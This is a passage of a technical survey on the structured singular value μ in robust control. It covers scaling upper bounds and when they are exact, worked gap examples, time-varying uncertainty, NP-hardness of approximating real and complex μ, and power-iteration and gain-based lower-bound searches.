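To see why this proves safety, suppose that some allowed Δ of size at most 1/β makes the loop singular. Then there is a nonzero v with u = Mv and v = Δu. Multiplying the matrix by v* on the left and v on the right gives

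u*Xu + j(v*Gu − u*Gv) − αv*Xv.

On a real block, v = δu, so v*Gu and u*Gv both equal δu*Gu and the middle term vanishes. The remaining difference is nonnegative because Δ commutes with X and has norm at most 1/β. This contradicts the condition, so no such Δ exists.

The G term therefore uses the fact that a real unknown, unlike a complex one, cannot shift the phase of a signal. The term is zero on signals that a real δ could produce, and it can make the expression negative on the others. For M = j the condition reads X − 2G − αX < 0. A large enough G satisfies it for every positive α, so the bound drops from 1 to the true value, 0.

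With two real unknowns, the improvement can disappear. Let M have rows (0, 1) and (j, 0). The determinant is 1 − jδ1δ2, so μ is again 0. G affects only the off-diagonal entries of the condition. The diagonal entries require x2 < αx1 and x1 < αx2, which can both hold only if α exceeds 1, so the bound stays at 1.

A tighter test looks for a multiplier, a matrix C that makes the Hermitian part of C(I − ΔM) positive definite for every allowed Δ. If one exists, I − ΔM is never singular. In this example, even C = I rules out singularity for errors up to √2, which lowers the bound to about 0.71. When all the unknowns are real, the expression is linear in them, so it is enough to test the corners of the box. But the number of corners doubles with each real parameter, so the computation becomes exponential again. A compromise is to test corners for a few of the real parameters and use G for the rest.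 The multiplier bounds are never worse than the (D,G) bound, but the example shows that they can still be far from μ.

### One signal or several

The gap between μ and the D-scaling bound has a simple description when every block is full, counting a single complex number as a full block of size one. A block of size at most 1/β can turn the signal ui into vi exactly when |vi| ≤ |ui|/β. So μ(M) is at least β exactly when there is one nonzero signal v, with u = Mv, such that

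|ui| ≥ β|vi| for every block i.

The D-scaling bound is at least β exactly when some collection of signals, not all zero, satisfies the same inequality in total, meaning that for each block the sum of |ui|² over the collection is at least β² times the sum of |vi|². *A Dual Formulation of Mixed and on the Losslessness of Scaling* (Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu, 1997) proves this equivalence in a form that also covers repeated and real blocks.

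For one direction, multiplying the inequality for each block by dᵢ² and adding the results shows that the total of |Du|² is at least β² times the total of |Dv|². Since DMD⁻¹ maps each Dv to the corresponding Du, its norm is at least β for every D. The converse uses convexity. If no D brings the norm below β, a plane separates two convex sets, and its coefficients supply the collection.

The bound is therefore exact whenever a single signal can replace the whole collection. Suppose M has already been scaled by the best D and has norm 1. For any signal, let the balance of block i be |ui|² − |vi|². M does not shrink any signal in the collection, so each signal's balances add up to zero, and with three blocks two of them determine the third. Over all unit-length signals that M does not shrink, the pairs of balances fill a convex region of the plane. The collection's average balance is zero, so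 zero lies in the region and some single signal attains it. Doyle gave this argument in 1982. With four blocks there are three independent balances, and the points can form a hollow shell with zero inside it, in which case no single signal attains zero.

This also gives a test that can confirm the bound is exact after the best scaling is found. If only one direction attains the norm at that scaling, the collection can contain only multiples of one signal. Packard and Doyle conclude that the bound then equals μ, whatever the number of blocks.

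### Where exactness is guaranteed

Meinsma and colleagues settled which structures make the (D,G) bound exact for every M. Let m be the number of scalar blocks, real or complex, and F the number of full blocks. The bound is always exact if and only if

2m + F ≤ 3.

In this count, a real unknown is a scalar block even if it appears only once, while a complex number that appears once is a full block. The condition holds for up to three full blocks, or for one scalar block with at most one full block. For every other structure, the bound is greater than μ for some matrix.

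These structures are small, and a performance requirement adds one full block. The robust performance test is therefore guaranteed to be exact for a plant with two full blocks of uncertainty, but not for one with three. The guarantee also holds for a plant with one uncertain real parameter, however often the parameter appears in the equations, but not for a plant with two.

Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss Constant*, use one of the exact cases. The Kreiss constant measures how far the state of a stable system can grow before it decays. They turn its computation at each frequency into a μ problem with one repeated real block and one full block, for which the convex program gives the exact value. The program runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. On their test matrices the computation took 2 seconds for a system with 10 states, 720 seconds with 30 and more than eight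 hours with 50. The time rises steeply because the scaling matrices for a repeated block have on the order of n² unknowns. Searching instead for the worst value of the real parameter took 22 seconds with 50 states and agreed to within about 0.2 percent.

Meinsma and colleagues also show that making a single unknown real can be enough to make the (D,G) bound inexact. Let M have rows (0, 1, j), (j, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). If all three unknowns are complex, the bound is exact and μ is √3, about 1.73. If the first unknown must be real, μ falls to 1, but the bound stays at √3.

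Scaling bounds are exact for some special matrices. When M has rank one, the (D,G) bound equals μ for any structure. Young proved this, and Meinsma and colleagues prove it again in a few lines. Rank one is also the easy case from the previous section. For matrices with no negative entries, Colombino and Smith proved that the D-scaling bound is exact for any number of complex blocks. The matrix with entries 100 and 0.01 is an example.

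When M is real, the upper bound is also exact for more full complex blocks. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (Troeng, 2020) proves this for up to five. The real and imaginary parts of a complex signal pass through a real matrix separately, so one complex signal counts as two real ones. A theorem by Barvinok on low-rank solutions then shows that two real signals are always enough to replace the collection when there are at most five blocks. M is complex in most applications, so Troeng's result rarely helps a control engineer directly.

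### Four blocks, and six

Morton and Doyle found the standard example of a gap with four complex scalars in 1985. Let M = UV*, where

U has rows (a, 0), (b, b), (b, jb), (−h, g(1 + j)),

V has rows (0, a), (b, −b), (b, −jb), (g(1 − j), h).

The constants satisfy a² = 2/γ, b² = 1/γ, g² = 1/(γ(√3 − 1)) and h² = (√3 − 1)/γ, where γ = 3 + √3, so a ≈ 0.650, b ≈ 0.460, g ≈ 0.537 and h ≈ 0.393. With these values, the columns of U are orthonormal, and so are those of V. Hence M has norm 1 and maps each column of V to the corresponding column of U.

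The two columns of V serve as the collection of signals. In the first block, M turns 0 into a for one signal and a into 0 for the other. In the second and third blocks, neither signal changes in size. In the fourth, one signal shrinks from g√2 to h and the other grows from h to g√2. The total over the two signals is therefore unchanged in every block, so no choice of D brings the norm below 1, and the bound is 1.

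For μ to be 1 as well, a single nonzero combination of the columns, with coefficients η1 and η2, would have to balance every block. The first block requires |η1| = |η2|. The second requires |η1 + η2| = |η1 − η2|, so η1 and η2 must be at right angles in the complex plane. The third requires |η1 + jη2| = |η1 − jη2|, so they must be parallel. Only η1 = η2 = 0 satisfies all three conditions.

So μ is below 1. Packard and Doyle put it at about 0.87 after an extensive search, and maximizing the spectral radius by hand gives 0.872. The loop tolerates every fixed error up to size 1.15, but the upper bound of 1 guarantees this only up to size 1, so the bound is about 15 percent too high. A National Instruments software manual uses the same matrix as an exercise. It first distorts M with random units, which raises the norm to 3.17, and the program's scaling then brings the norm back to 1, the lowest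 any D can give.

Troeng's example with a real matrix has six complex scalars. Again M = UV*, and now

U has columns (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1), all divided by 2,

V has columns (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), all divided by √2.

The three columns of V together balance every block, so the bound is 1. For μ to equal 1, a single combination of the columns with coefficients η1, η2 and η3 would also have to balance every block. That requires |η1 + η2|² and |η1 − η2|² to both equal 2|η3|², and likewise for the other pairs. The coefficients would then be three nonzero complex numbers of equal size, each at right angles to the other two. This is impossible in a plane, so μ is below 1.

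With repeated blocks, the gap between μ and the bound can be wider even with fewer unknowns. Packard and Doyle give a 4-by-4 matrix with two complex unknowns, each repeated twice, for which μ stays below 1 while the bound comes arbitrarily close to 1 + √2, about 2.41. Treil proved that for complex scalars the ratio of the bound to μ can exceed any limit as the number of blocks grows. For real μ, Fu's *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* rules out any guaranteed factor for a polynomial-time bound unless P = NP.

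### The bound is exact for errors that change

The definition of μ allows an uncertain component to be anything within its limits, as long as its behaviour doesn't change over time. If its behaviour may change over time, the D-scaling bound becomes exact.

In the four-block example, suppose the input to M alternates between the two columns of V, with the first at odd steps and the second at even steps. The output then alternates between the two columns of U. The first component receives a at odd steps and must output a at even steps, so it only needs to delay its input by one step. The second and third components pass their input through unchanged at odd steps and flip its sign at even steps. The fourth delays its input by one step and changes its phase by an amount that alternates. None of the four amplifies its input, so each has size 1, and together they keep the oscillation going forever.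 Fixed errors would need size 1.15 to do the same.

A time-varying component can thus produce a collection of signals one after another. It may store energy from one signal and release it during the next, so the energy only has to balance in total.

The matrix behind the 1 + √2 gap gives an even simpler picture. Its first block can stand for a delay of one time step and its second for a parameter δ. With constants a and γ between 0 and 1, the state then evolves as

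x(t + 1) = S(δ)x(t), where S(δ) has rows (0, 1/r) and (γr, 0) and r = (1 + aδ)/(1 − aδ).

For any fixed δ the eigenvalues are ±√γ, so the state decays to zero. If δ instead switches between 1 and −1 at every step, one component of the state is multiplied by γ((1 + a)/(1 − a))² over two steps. With a = γ = 0.5 that factor is 4.5, so the state grows exponentially. A bound below 1 would rule out this growth, so the bound is at least 1 for this matrix.

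In a real plant M also depends on frequency. A component that changes quickly can turn an oscillation at one frequency into one at another, so the signals in the collection can have different frequencies, and a single D has to work for all of them. Shamma (1994), in *Robust stability with time-varying structured uncertainty*, proved that a loop with such components is robustly stable only if one constant scaling brings the norm below the small gain limit. Megretski and Treil proved a similar result. Unlike the exactness rules for fixed errors, it holds for any number of blocks. Treil adds that the result is the same if the components are nonlinear, whether or not they also change with time. Ball and colleagues trace the version with repeated blocks to Paganini's 1996 dissertation and extend it to full blocks that repeat.

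Engineers usually choose a separate D at each frequency, which gives a smaller bound than using one D for all of them. Poolla and Tikku showed that this version is exact for components that vary arbitrarily slowly, which can shift a signal's frequency only slightly. If μ is below 1 at every frequency but this bound peaks above 1, the loop stays stable under every fixed error of size at most 1. However, some drifting error of that size can destabilise it, no matter how slow the drift is required to be.

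How pessimistic the bound is therefore depends partly on what the engineer believes about the plant. If a component ages, heats up or has unmodelled nonlinear behaviour, a guarantee that covers only fixed errors may overstate the system's robustness. For a mass that is unknown but constant, the bound covers variations that cannot occur.

The (D,G) bound has a similar but less physical interpretation. With constant D and G, it is exact if we allow each real parameter to be any self-adjoint time-varying operator, the operator counterpart of a real number. Except for time-varying gains, these operators depend on future inputs, so no physical device could implement them.

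### One certificate for all errors

Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2003), in *Extended Matrix Cube Theorems with Applications to μ-Theory in Control*, compare the bound with a different quantity, for uncertain components that have no memory. Their system moves in discrete steps,

z(t + 1) = ρΔ(t)M z(t),

where Δ(t) is any complex matrix of the allowed structure with size at most 1. It may change at every step, and ρ sets the overall level of uncertainty.

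A Lyapunov certificate for a matrix A is a positive definite matrix Y for which A*YA − Y is negative definite. It proves stability because z*Yz shrinks at every step. Every stable matrix has a certificate, and every ρΔM has one exactly when ρ < 1/μ. If Δ may change from step to step, separate certificates don't prove stability, as the switching example shows, but a single Y that works for every allowed Δ does. Let ρ* be the level up to which such a common certificate exists.

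Writing μ̂ for the D-scaling bound, Ben-Tal and colleagues show that

1/μ̂ ≤ ρ* ≤ 1/μ.

If the structure has no repeated scalar blocks, ρ* is also at most 4/π times 1/μ̂. The bound therefore underestimates the largest level at which a common certificate exists by a factor of at most about 1.27, regardless of the number or size of the blocks. With repeated scalar blocks, the factor can grow, but only in proportion to the square root of the size of the largest one. Computing ρ* itself is NP-hard in general. The theorem covers only certificates of this quadratic form, and a system without one may still be stable.

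The factor 4/π applies to Treil's matrices because their uncertainty consists of separate complex scalars. For these matrices, μ̂ is therefore within 27 percent of 1/ρ*, so nearly all of the large gap that Treil found between μ and μ̂ must lie between μ and 1/ρ*. This means that each fixed error has its own proof of stability up to a level far above the highest level at which a single proof can cover every error.

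## Can any fast method guarantee a close answer?

The factor 4/π in the theorem by Ben-Tal and colleagues compares the D-scaling bound with the limit of common Lyapunov certificates, not with μ. An engineer would rather have a guarantee about μ itself: a factor K, known in advance, such that a polynomial-time method always returns a number μ̂ with

μ ≤ μ̂ ≤ Kμ.

Suppose a fast method computed an upper bound μ̂ that was never more than K times μ. If K were 1.1 and μ̂ were 1.05, μ would lie between about 0.95 and 1.05. For real unknowns, no fast method can guarantee this for any constant K, however large, unless P = NP. For separate complex unknowns, D-scaling guarantees a factor K that grows with the number of blocks. Whether some fast method can guarantee a constant factor in that case is an open question.

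### Real unknowns

A quantity can be NP-hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate closely, as in the graph construction that Foniok writes out. There μ equals nℓ − 2m + 4c, where n is the number of vertices, m the number of edges, ℓ = 2m + 1 and c the size of the largest cut. Every graph has a cut containing at least half its edges, so μ lies between nℓ and nℓ + 2m. These bounds differ by less than one part in n. For a graph with 100 vertices, the number of edges is therefore enough to estimate μ to within 1 percent, and the hard part is finding the exact value within that range.

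In 1994 Coxson and DeMarco proved that even approximating real μ to within some small fixed percentage is NP-hard. They built on a recent proof of the same result for the largest cut in a graph. In 1996 Onur Toker proved that much looser approximations are also NP-hard. According to Fu, Toker's theorem covers any approximation factor that grows more slowly than the dimension n of the matrix, such as √n.

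In 1997, Fu proved that deciding whether real μ is zero is NP-hard. It follows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper or lower bound within any factor K of real μ, even if K grows exponentially with n.

### From a logical formula to a determinant

Fu starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which uses "or" to join three true-or-false variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true.

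Take the single clause "x1 or x2 or x3", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The sum y = x1 + x2 + x3 counts the true variables. (A negated variable x would enter the sum as 1 − x.) The clause holds if y is 1, 2 or 3, and it fails if y is 0. The expression

(1 − y)²(1 − y/2)²(1 − y/3)²

is therefore 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails.

The unknowns in a μ problem are real numbers, though, and may take values such as 0.4. Fu therefore adds a term xi²(xi − 1)² for each variable, which is zero only if xi is 0 or 1. Let f(x) be the sum of all the terms. No term is negative, so f is zero only where every term is zero, which happens only at an assignment that satisfies the formula. For the single clause, f is zero at seven of the eight corners of the cube and 1 at (0, 0, 0). Halfway along an edge, at (1/2, 0, 0), it is about 0.16.

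If no assignment satisfies a formula, its polynomial has no real zeros. The shortest example is "(x or x or x) and (not x or not x or not x)". Its polynomial equals 1 at x = 0 and x = 1. It dips between those points but never falls below 0.045.

Fu assumes that the all-false assignment does not satisfy the formula, which is quick to check, and divides f by f(0). The result equals 1 at the origin, as any determinant of the form det(I − ΔM) must.

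The second half of the proof turns f into such a determinant. The method is to remove one factor at a time from the terms of high degree, adding a row and a column each time. The polynomial 1 − 2x + x² needs only one step. Its term x² is x times x, and the matrix with rows

(1 − 2x, −x) and (x, 1)

has determinant 1 − 2x + x². Now every entry has degree at most one, so the matrix can be written as I − xM, where M has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The unknown x appears twice along the diagonal of Δ.

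The same steps work for any polynomial. For the single clause, whose polynomial has three variables and degree six, they add fewer than 300 rows. Each variable needs its own copy of the enlarged matrix, so the final M has at most 888 rows. The size of M grows only polynomially with the number of variables, so this is a valid reduction.

If the formula can be satisfied, the determinant is zero at some point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. That point is not the origin, so its largest coordinate is 1. The determinant is not zero at any real point with a coordinate other than 0 or 1, so μ = 1. If the formula cannot be satisfied, the determinant is never zero and μ = 0.

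Suppose a fast method guaranteed an upper bound within a factor K of μ, however large K is. For an unsatisfiable formula, μ is 0, so the method would have to return 0. For a satisfiable one, it would return at least 1. The method would therefore solve 3-SAT. So would a fast method that guaranteed a lower bound of at least some fixed positive fraction of μ, because that bound would be positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

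The theorem about ratios to zero matters in practice because the construction separates 0 from 1, and multiplying M by 10 separates 0 from 10. So it is NP-hard even to tell a loop that tolerates errors of any size from one that fails at a tenth of the specified range. The difficulty is not limited to harmless errors, such as a bound of 0.01 when the true value is 0.

Fu and Soura Dasgupta later extended the result to other ways of measuring the combined error, such as the square root of the sum of the squares in place of the largest single error. In their construction each unknown appears only twice. Some repetition is necessary if M is real, because a computer can quickly check whether μ is zero when each real unknown appears once. In that case the determinant is 1 plus a sum of products of different unknowns. If there are any such products, take one with the fewest unknowns and set all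 the other unknowns to zero. This leaves 1 plus a constant times that product, which equals zero for some real values. So μ is zero only if the determinant is constant, which happens exactly when no signal can travel round a loop in M.

### Isolated values and sudden jumps

An obvious objection to Fu's theorem is that his matrices are highly unusual. The determinant touches zero at isolated points and never becomes negative, so any upward shift, however small, removes the zeros.

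The two-by-two matrix above behaves this way. Its rows are (2, 1) and (−1, 0), and with one repeated real unknown x the determinant is (1 − x)², so μ = 1. Changing the first column by about one percent, to 1.98 and −0.99, gives a determinant proportional to 1.01 − 2x + x², which has no real zeros, so μ = 0. A change of the same size in the other direction gives 0.99 − 2x + x², which is zero at x = 0.9, so μ is about 1.11. If the engineer knows the entries of M only to within one percent, real μ could be 1.11 or 0.

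Models always have limited precision, and *µ analysis with real parametric uncertainty* concludes that such jumps cast serious doubt on real μ as a measure of robustness in the cases where they occur. Packard and Pandey (1993), in *Continuity properties of the real/complex structured singular value*, proved that a tiny change in M can make μ drop abruptly but not rise abruptly. For purely complex uncertainty, μ has no jumps.

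The direction matters because a sudden drop looks like safety. MathWorks' *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins*, a demonstration from the company that makes the MATLAB software, shows this with a mass on a spring. The mass and the stiffness are 1, and the damping is 1 + δ with δ real. The system can sustain an oscillation at frequency ω only if

δ = −1 + j(1 − ω²)/ω.

This is a real number only at ω = 1, where it is −1 and the damping vanishes. Real μ is therefore 1 at that frequency and 0 at every other. The software computed μ at 40 frequencies between 0.1 and 10, none of them exactly 1, and reported an infinite stability margin, although the true margin is 1. The bounds were right at each frequency checked, but the peak fell between two of them.

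MathWorks' remedy is to add a small complex uncertainty to each real one. In the example, the damping becomes 1 + 0.95δr + 0.05δc, where δr is real and δc complex. Together they cover the original range and only slightly more. With the same 40 frequencies, the computed margin falls from infinity to 2.36. At the nearest grid point, ω = 1.06, the required δ has an imaginary part of 0.118. Only the 0.05δc term can supply it, so δc must have size 0.118/0.05 = 2.36. With 200 frequencies, the margin is 1.006. The peak now has some width, so a finer grid can find it, but a coarse grid still overestimates the margin.

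The two-by-two example shows why this works. The one percent change moves the value of x that makes the matrix singular from 1 to 1 ± 0.1j. A real unknown cannot take either of these values, but adding a small complex part allows it to.

Fu's argument also fails once complex parts are added. Every nonconstant polynomial has complex zeros, so μ is now positive for unsatisfiable formulas too, and testing whether it is zero no longer solves 3-SAT. The modified μ even has a finite guarantee, which comes from comparing it with the complex μ, the value computed as if every unknown were complex. The sum 0.95δr + 0.05δc is a complex number no larger in magnitude than the larger of δr and δc, so the modified μ is at most the complex μ. Also, δc alone can produce any complex error of size s if it may grow to 20s, so the modified μ is at least a twentieth of the complex μ. Any guarantee for the complex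 μ therefore carries over with an extra factor of 20. This guarantee is weak, but Fu's theorem rules out even a guarantee this weak for the original problem.

Engineers can defend the added uncertainty on physical grounds, since unmodelled dynamics always shift the phase of a signal a little. *µ analysis with real parametric uncertainty* adds that, under mild assumptions, a problem with some complex uncertainty is continuous even without the added uncertainty, and the performance block is itself complex. Continuity does not make exact computation easy, as the hardness theorems of Braatz and colleagues and of Toker and Özbay show.

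Fu thought the search for efficient algorithms should continue despite his theorem. He suggested focusing on small and medium-sized problems, exploiting extra structure, choosing a different measure of robustness, or accepting methods that take exponential time in the worst case but work well in practice.

### Complex unknowns: a guarantee that weakens with size

For complex blocks, D-scaling has a guarantee. In *On the gap between structured singular values and their upper bounds* (1993), Megretski used a geometric argument to prove that the gap grows at most linearly with the number of uncertain blocks, n. As Treil states the result, the ratio of the bound to μ is at most C·n, where C is a constant that does not depend on the matrix.

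For n separate complex scalars, a short argument with random signals gives a somewhat stronger guarantee of the same kind. If M is scaled so that the D-scaling bound is 1, the result of Meinsma and colleagues in the previous section gives a collection of signals v, with u = Mv, such that for every component i, the sum of |ui|² over the collection is at least the sum of |vi|². Adding these signals together with independent random weights from the complex normal distribution gives one random signal for which, on average, |ui|² is still at least as large as |vi|² in every component.

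A particular draw may still fail in some component, meaning that |ui| is less than c|vi| for a chosen number c below 1. The chance of this in any one component is at most c²/(1 + c²), and the worst case is when ui and vi are independent. The chance of failure in at least one of the n components is therefore at most nc²/(1 + c²), which is below 1 whenever c is below 1/√(n − 1). For any such c, some draw succeeds in every component, and that single signal is enough to show that μ is at least c.

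The D-scaling bound is therefore at most √(n − 1) times μ. For n = 2 this factor is 1, which agrees with the bound being exact for two blocks. For n = 4 it is about 1.73, although the bound in Morton and Doyle's example is only about 15 percent too high. For n = 100 it is just under 10, so a bound of 1 guarantees only that μ lies between 0.1 and 1. That range is of little use to an engineer, but the guarantee holds for every matrix of that size.

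With repeated scalars, however, the gap can be arbitrarily large even if the number of blocks is fixed, according to Ball and colleagues.

### Treil's crowded curve

In numerical experiments with complex scalars, the D-scaling bound was always close to μ, and control theorists conjectured that the ratio of the bound to μ never exceeds some constant, perhaps 2, however many unknowns there are. Toker and Bram de Jager recorded the conjecture in a 1999 collection of open problems. Treil refuted it with an example from the theory of singular integrals.

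The Cauchy integral S acts on signals that assign a complex number f(s) to each point s of a smooth closed curve in the plane. Its output is another signal on the same curve, whose value at a point t is the sum, over all other points s, of f(s)/(s − t), divided by πj. Points near t therefore get the most weight, and the phase of each contribution depends on the direction from t to s. The uncertainty multiplies the signal at each point by its own unknown complex number, so there are infinitely many separate scalars.

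For this operator μ is 1, whatever the shape of the curve. Any signal on the curve is the sum of two parts, one that extends to a smooth (analytic) function inside the curve and one that extends to such a function outside it. S keeps the first part and reverses the sign of the second. If the uncertainty equals 1 everywhere, I − SΔ sends every signal of the first kind to zero, so it is singular and μ is at least 1. A classical theorem on singular integral equations shows that I − SΔ is invertible whenever the magnitude of the uncertainty stays below some fixed number less than 1, so μ is at most 1.

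The D-scaling bound, in contrast, depends strongly on the curve's shape. Treil measures how crowded the curve is by the largest ratio, over all discs, of the length of curve inside the disc to the disc's radius. For a straight line this ratio is 2. For a curve that runs back and forth through the same disc, crossing it a hundred times, it is roughly 200.

Inside a crowded disc, Treil picks two pieces of the curve in opposite corners. The directions from points of one piece to points of the other all lie within the same quarter-turn, so a suitable signal on the first piece makes contributions to the second that add up instead of cancelling. The more curve the disc contains, the larger the total. Rescaling can weaken the transfer from the first piece to the second only by strengthening the transfer back. Treil concludes that the norm after any rescaling is at least the crowding number divided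 by 10√2π, or about 44. A sufficiently crowded curve therefore makes this norm as large as desired while μ stays at 1.

To get an ordinary matrix, Treil cuts the curve into short arcs and replaces each signal by its average on each arc, which leaves one complex unknown per arc. The lower estimate of the D-scaling bound still holds after this step, which is easy to show. Most of the paper is devoted to proving that μ does not grow much and is at most 10 once the arcs are short enough. The ratio of the bound to μ is then at least the crowding number divided by about 444. Since the crowding number has no upper limit, neither does the ratio.

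By these estimates, a ratio above 2 requires a crowding number of nearly 900, so the curve has to cross one disc about 440 times, and each crossing has to be cut into many arcs. The constants in the proof are crude, and much smaller matrices may have the same ratio. Still, the size of the construction is consistent with numerical experiments not having found a large gap.

The proof gives no rate of growth because it does not establish how short the arcs must be. Treil suspected that the true ratio grows much more slowly than Megretski's linear estimate, like C·log n, which would also explain the experiments. He left open the rate for large n and the exact worst case for small n, and asked for an example that needs only algebra.

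### Fu's open question

Treil's theorem concerns one particular method. Another polynomial-time method might still approximate complex μ to within a constant factor, and hardness results for real μ do not rule this out. In *Approximation of Complex µ*, Fu asked two questions about complex blocks that are not repeated scalars. The first is whether there is some relative error, however small, within which approximating μ is NP-hard. The second is whether approximation is NP-hard for every constant error, however large. He conjectured that both answers are yes and rated the first question "moderate" and the second "difficult".

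If constant-factor approximation is NP-hard, the growth that Treil found is partly a property of the problem, and no fast replacement for D-scaling can avoid it. If it isn't, there is a bound, not yet found, that is better than D-scaling for large numbers of complex blocks.

Fu's later survey still lists both questions as open, and no paper up to December 2026 seems to have announced an answer. In October 2026, Noferini and Poloni cited the theorems of 1994 and 1998 for the hardness of μ, and those theorems concern exact computation.

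The other problem in that survey is to decide whether a constant matrix K exists that stabilises a given plant when the controller only multiplies the measurements by K. Its complexity was open for decades until *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* (2026) settled it. The author used ChatGPT 5.6 and Claude Opus 5 for ideas, code to check the results numerically, writing and adversarial review.

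If complex scalars may be repeated, Fu's first question has a short answer, which uses a variant of the 1994 construction. Take a graph with n vertices and give each vertex a complex unknown δi that appears twice in Δ, as before, together with one further complex unknown δc. Let x be the vector of the δi, and let L be the matrix for which xᵀLx is the sum of (xi − xj)² over all edges. If M has rows of blocks

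(0, 0, w), (L, 0, 0), (0, wᵀ, 0),

where w is the vector of ones, then

det(I − MΔ) = 1 − δc·xᵀLx.

Let F be the largest value of |xᵀLx| when every xᵢ has size at most 1. If all the unknowns have size at most r, then |δc·xᵀLx| can reach r³F. The determinant can therefore first be zero when r³F = 1, so μ, which is 1/r at that point, is the cube root of F.

Letting the unknowns be complex does not change the maximum here, unlike in the earlier example with x1² − x2². Multiplying all the xi by the same phase can make xᵀLx a nonnegative real number without changing its size. Writing x = a + jb with a and b real, this number equals aᵀLa − bᵀLb. Since bᵀLb is never negative, the number is at most aᵀLa, so some real x attains the maximum. The function is convex for real x, so some corner of the box also attains the maximum. At a corner, each cut edge contributes 4 and every other edge contributes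 0, so F is four times the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, F = 8 and μ = 2.

A method that always found μ to within 1 percent would therefore find the largest cut to within about 3 percent. Approximating the largest cut to within some fixed percentage is NP-hard, so approximating complex μ with repeated scalars to within about a third of that percentage is also NP-hard.

The argument does not apply to the blocks in Fu's question. If the two copies of each δi are independent, the construction instead gives the largest sum of |zi − zj|² over the edges, where the zi are complex numbers of size at most 1. For a triangle, three numbers spaced evenly around the unit circle give a maximum of 9 rather than 8, so the maximum no longer corresponds to the number of edges in a cut.

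## How are lower bounds found, and how large is the gap in measured cases?

For real unknowns, the scaling bounds have no general guarantee of being close to μ, and for separate complex unknowns the guarantee weakens as their number grows. For a particular matrix, an engineer can learn much more by searching for a destabilizing uncertainty. Any that the search finds gives a lower bound on μ, and neither bound can be off by more than the gap between them.

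### The search as an eigenvalue problem

Let Δ = Q/β be a candidate uncertainty, where Q has the allowed structure and size at most 1. The matrix I − MΔ is singular exactly when β is an eigenvalue of QM. So μ is the largest positive eigenvalue that QM can have for any such Q.

If all the blocks are complex, multiplying Q by a phase turns any eigenvalue of QM into a positive number of the same size. It is then enough to make the spectral radius ρ(QM) as large as possible. Doyle showed in 1982 that the search can also ignore every Q that is not unitary, so that

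μ(M) = max ρ(QM) over all unitary Q of the allowed structure.

For separate complex numbers, Q is diagonal with entries of magnitude 1, so the search is only over their phases. It is still hard because ρ(QM) can have many local maxima.

Young and Doyle (1997) proved in *A Lower Bound for the Mixed µ Problem* that a real unknown changes the formula in two ways. Its entry in Q must range over the whole interval from −1 to 1, and only real eigenvalues of QM count, because a real unknown cannot rotate a phase. Treating the real unknowns as complex still gives a valid upper bound, but not a valid lower bound, because the Δ found by the search might contain a complex mass or stiffness.

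### The power iteration

The standard search method extends the power method for eigenvalues, which multiplies a vector by a matrix again and again until its direction settles. Packard, Fan and Doyle published it for complex blocks in 1988. With separate complex numbers as unknowns, it starts from two unit vectors b and w and repeats four steps:

1. Multiply b by M and scale the result to length 1. Call it a.
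2. Form z by taking the magnitude of each entry from w and its phase from a.
3. Multiply z by M* and scale the result to length 1. This is the new w.
4. Form the new b by taking the magnitude of each entry from a and its phase from w.

If the vectors stop changing and both scalings divide by the same number β, then b and a have entries of equal magnitude, so b = Qa for some diagonal matrix Q of phases. Step 1 gives Mb = βa, so QMb = βb. Therefore β is an eigenvalue of QM, and Δ = Q/β is a destabilizing uncertainty of size 1/β. Each round takes only two matrix-vector products, so the method is fast.

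Young and Doyle showed that μ is always one of the resting points, except in some degenerate cases. Other resting points are only local maxima, and the iteration may end at one of them. It may also never converge. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 100) and (0.01, 0) has μ = 1. If both entries of b and w start equal, b is proportional to (1, 0.0001) after one round and returns to its starting value after two. The scaling factor in step 1 alternates forever between about 70.7 and 0.014. As can happen in the ordinary power method, the iteration fails to converge because QM has two eigenvalues of the same size, here 1 and −1, so neither dominates.

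The failure does little harm here, because the phases give Q = I in every round and the spectral radius ρ(QM) is 1, which equals μ. With complex blocks, software can always report ρ(QM) for the last Q as a valid lower bound. Scaling M first also helps. The best D turns this matrix into one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the iteration then converges immediately from the same starting vectors.

### Why real unknowns are worse

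For a real unknown, the iteration keeps a value q between −1 and 1, adjusting it each round and clipping it at the ends of the interval. This often produces endless cycles. A bound can still be computed from a real eigenvalue of QM for the last Q, but if every unknown is real, QM usually has no such eigenvalue and the reported bound is 0. A single complex block is enough to fix this, because its phase can be adjusted until an eigenvalue becomes real.

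In an aircraft example from MathWorks with only real unknowns, the power iteration returned a lower bound of zero at most frequencies. Seiler, Balas and Packard tested it on a flight-control problem with four real unknowns in *A Gain-Based Lower Bound Algorithm for Real and Mixed µ Problems*, and it converged at six of 500 frequencies.

Exact searches exist for small problems. At a fixed frequency, setting the real and imaginary parts of the determinant to zero gives two equations. ONERA describes a 1990 method by Dailey that sets all but two unknowns to the ends of their range and solves for the other two. For N unknowns, the method has N(N − 1)·2ᴺ⁻³ cases to try at each trial size, which is 11,520 for ten unknowns and about 50 million for twenty.

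### Driving a gain to infinity

Seiler and colleagues search for a large gain instead of a singular matrix. They inject a disturbance into one channel of the loop and read an error from the same channel. The gain from disturbance to error is a diagonal entry of (I − MΔ)⁻¹, which grows without limit as I − MΔ approaches a singular matrix.

The algorithm picks a target between the current lower and upper bounds, at first three quarters of the way up. It looks for the Δ with the largest gain among those small enough to beat the target. To do this, it changes one unknown at a time and finds the best value of each exactly. If the determinant for this Δ is below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁷, the lower bound rises. If not, the next target is lower. The disturbance moves to a different channel on each attempt.

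On the flight-control problem, this took about 65 seconds for all 500 frequencies, compared with 33 for the power iteration, and found a lower bound of 1.61. The destabilizing errors were −0.358, 0.620, −0.621 and 0.621. They put two poles of the loop at 177 radians per second with a real part of about −6·10⁻⁹, which is practically at the edge of instability.

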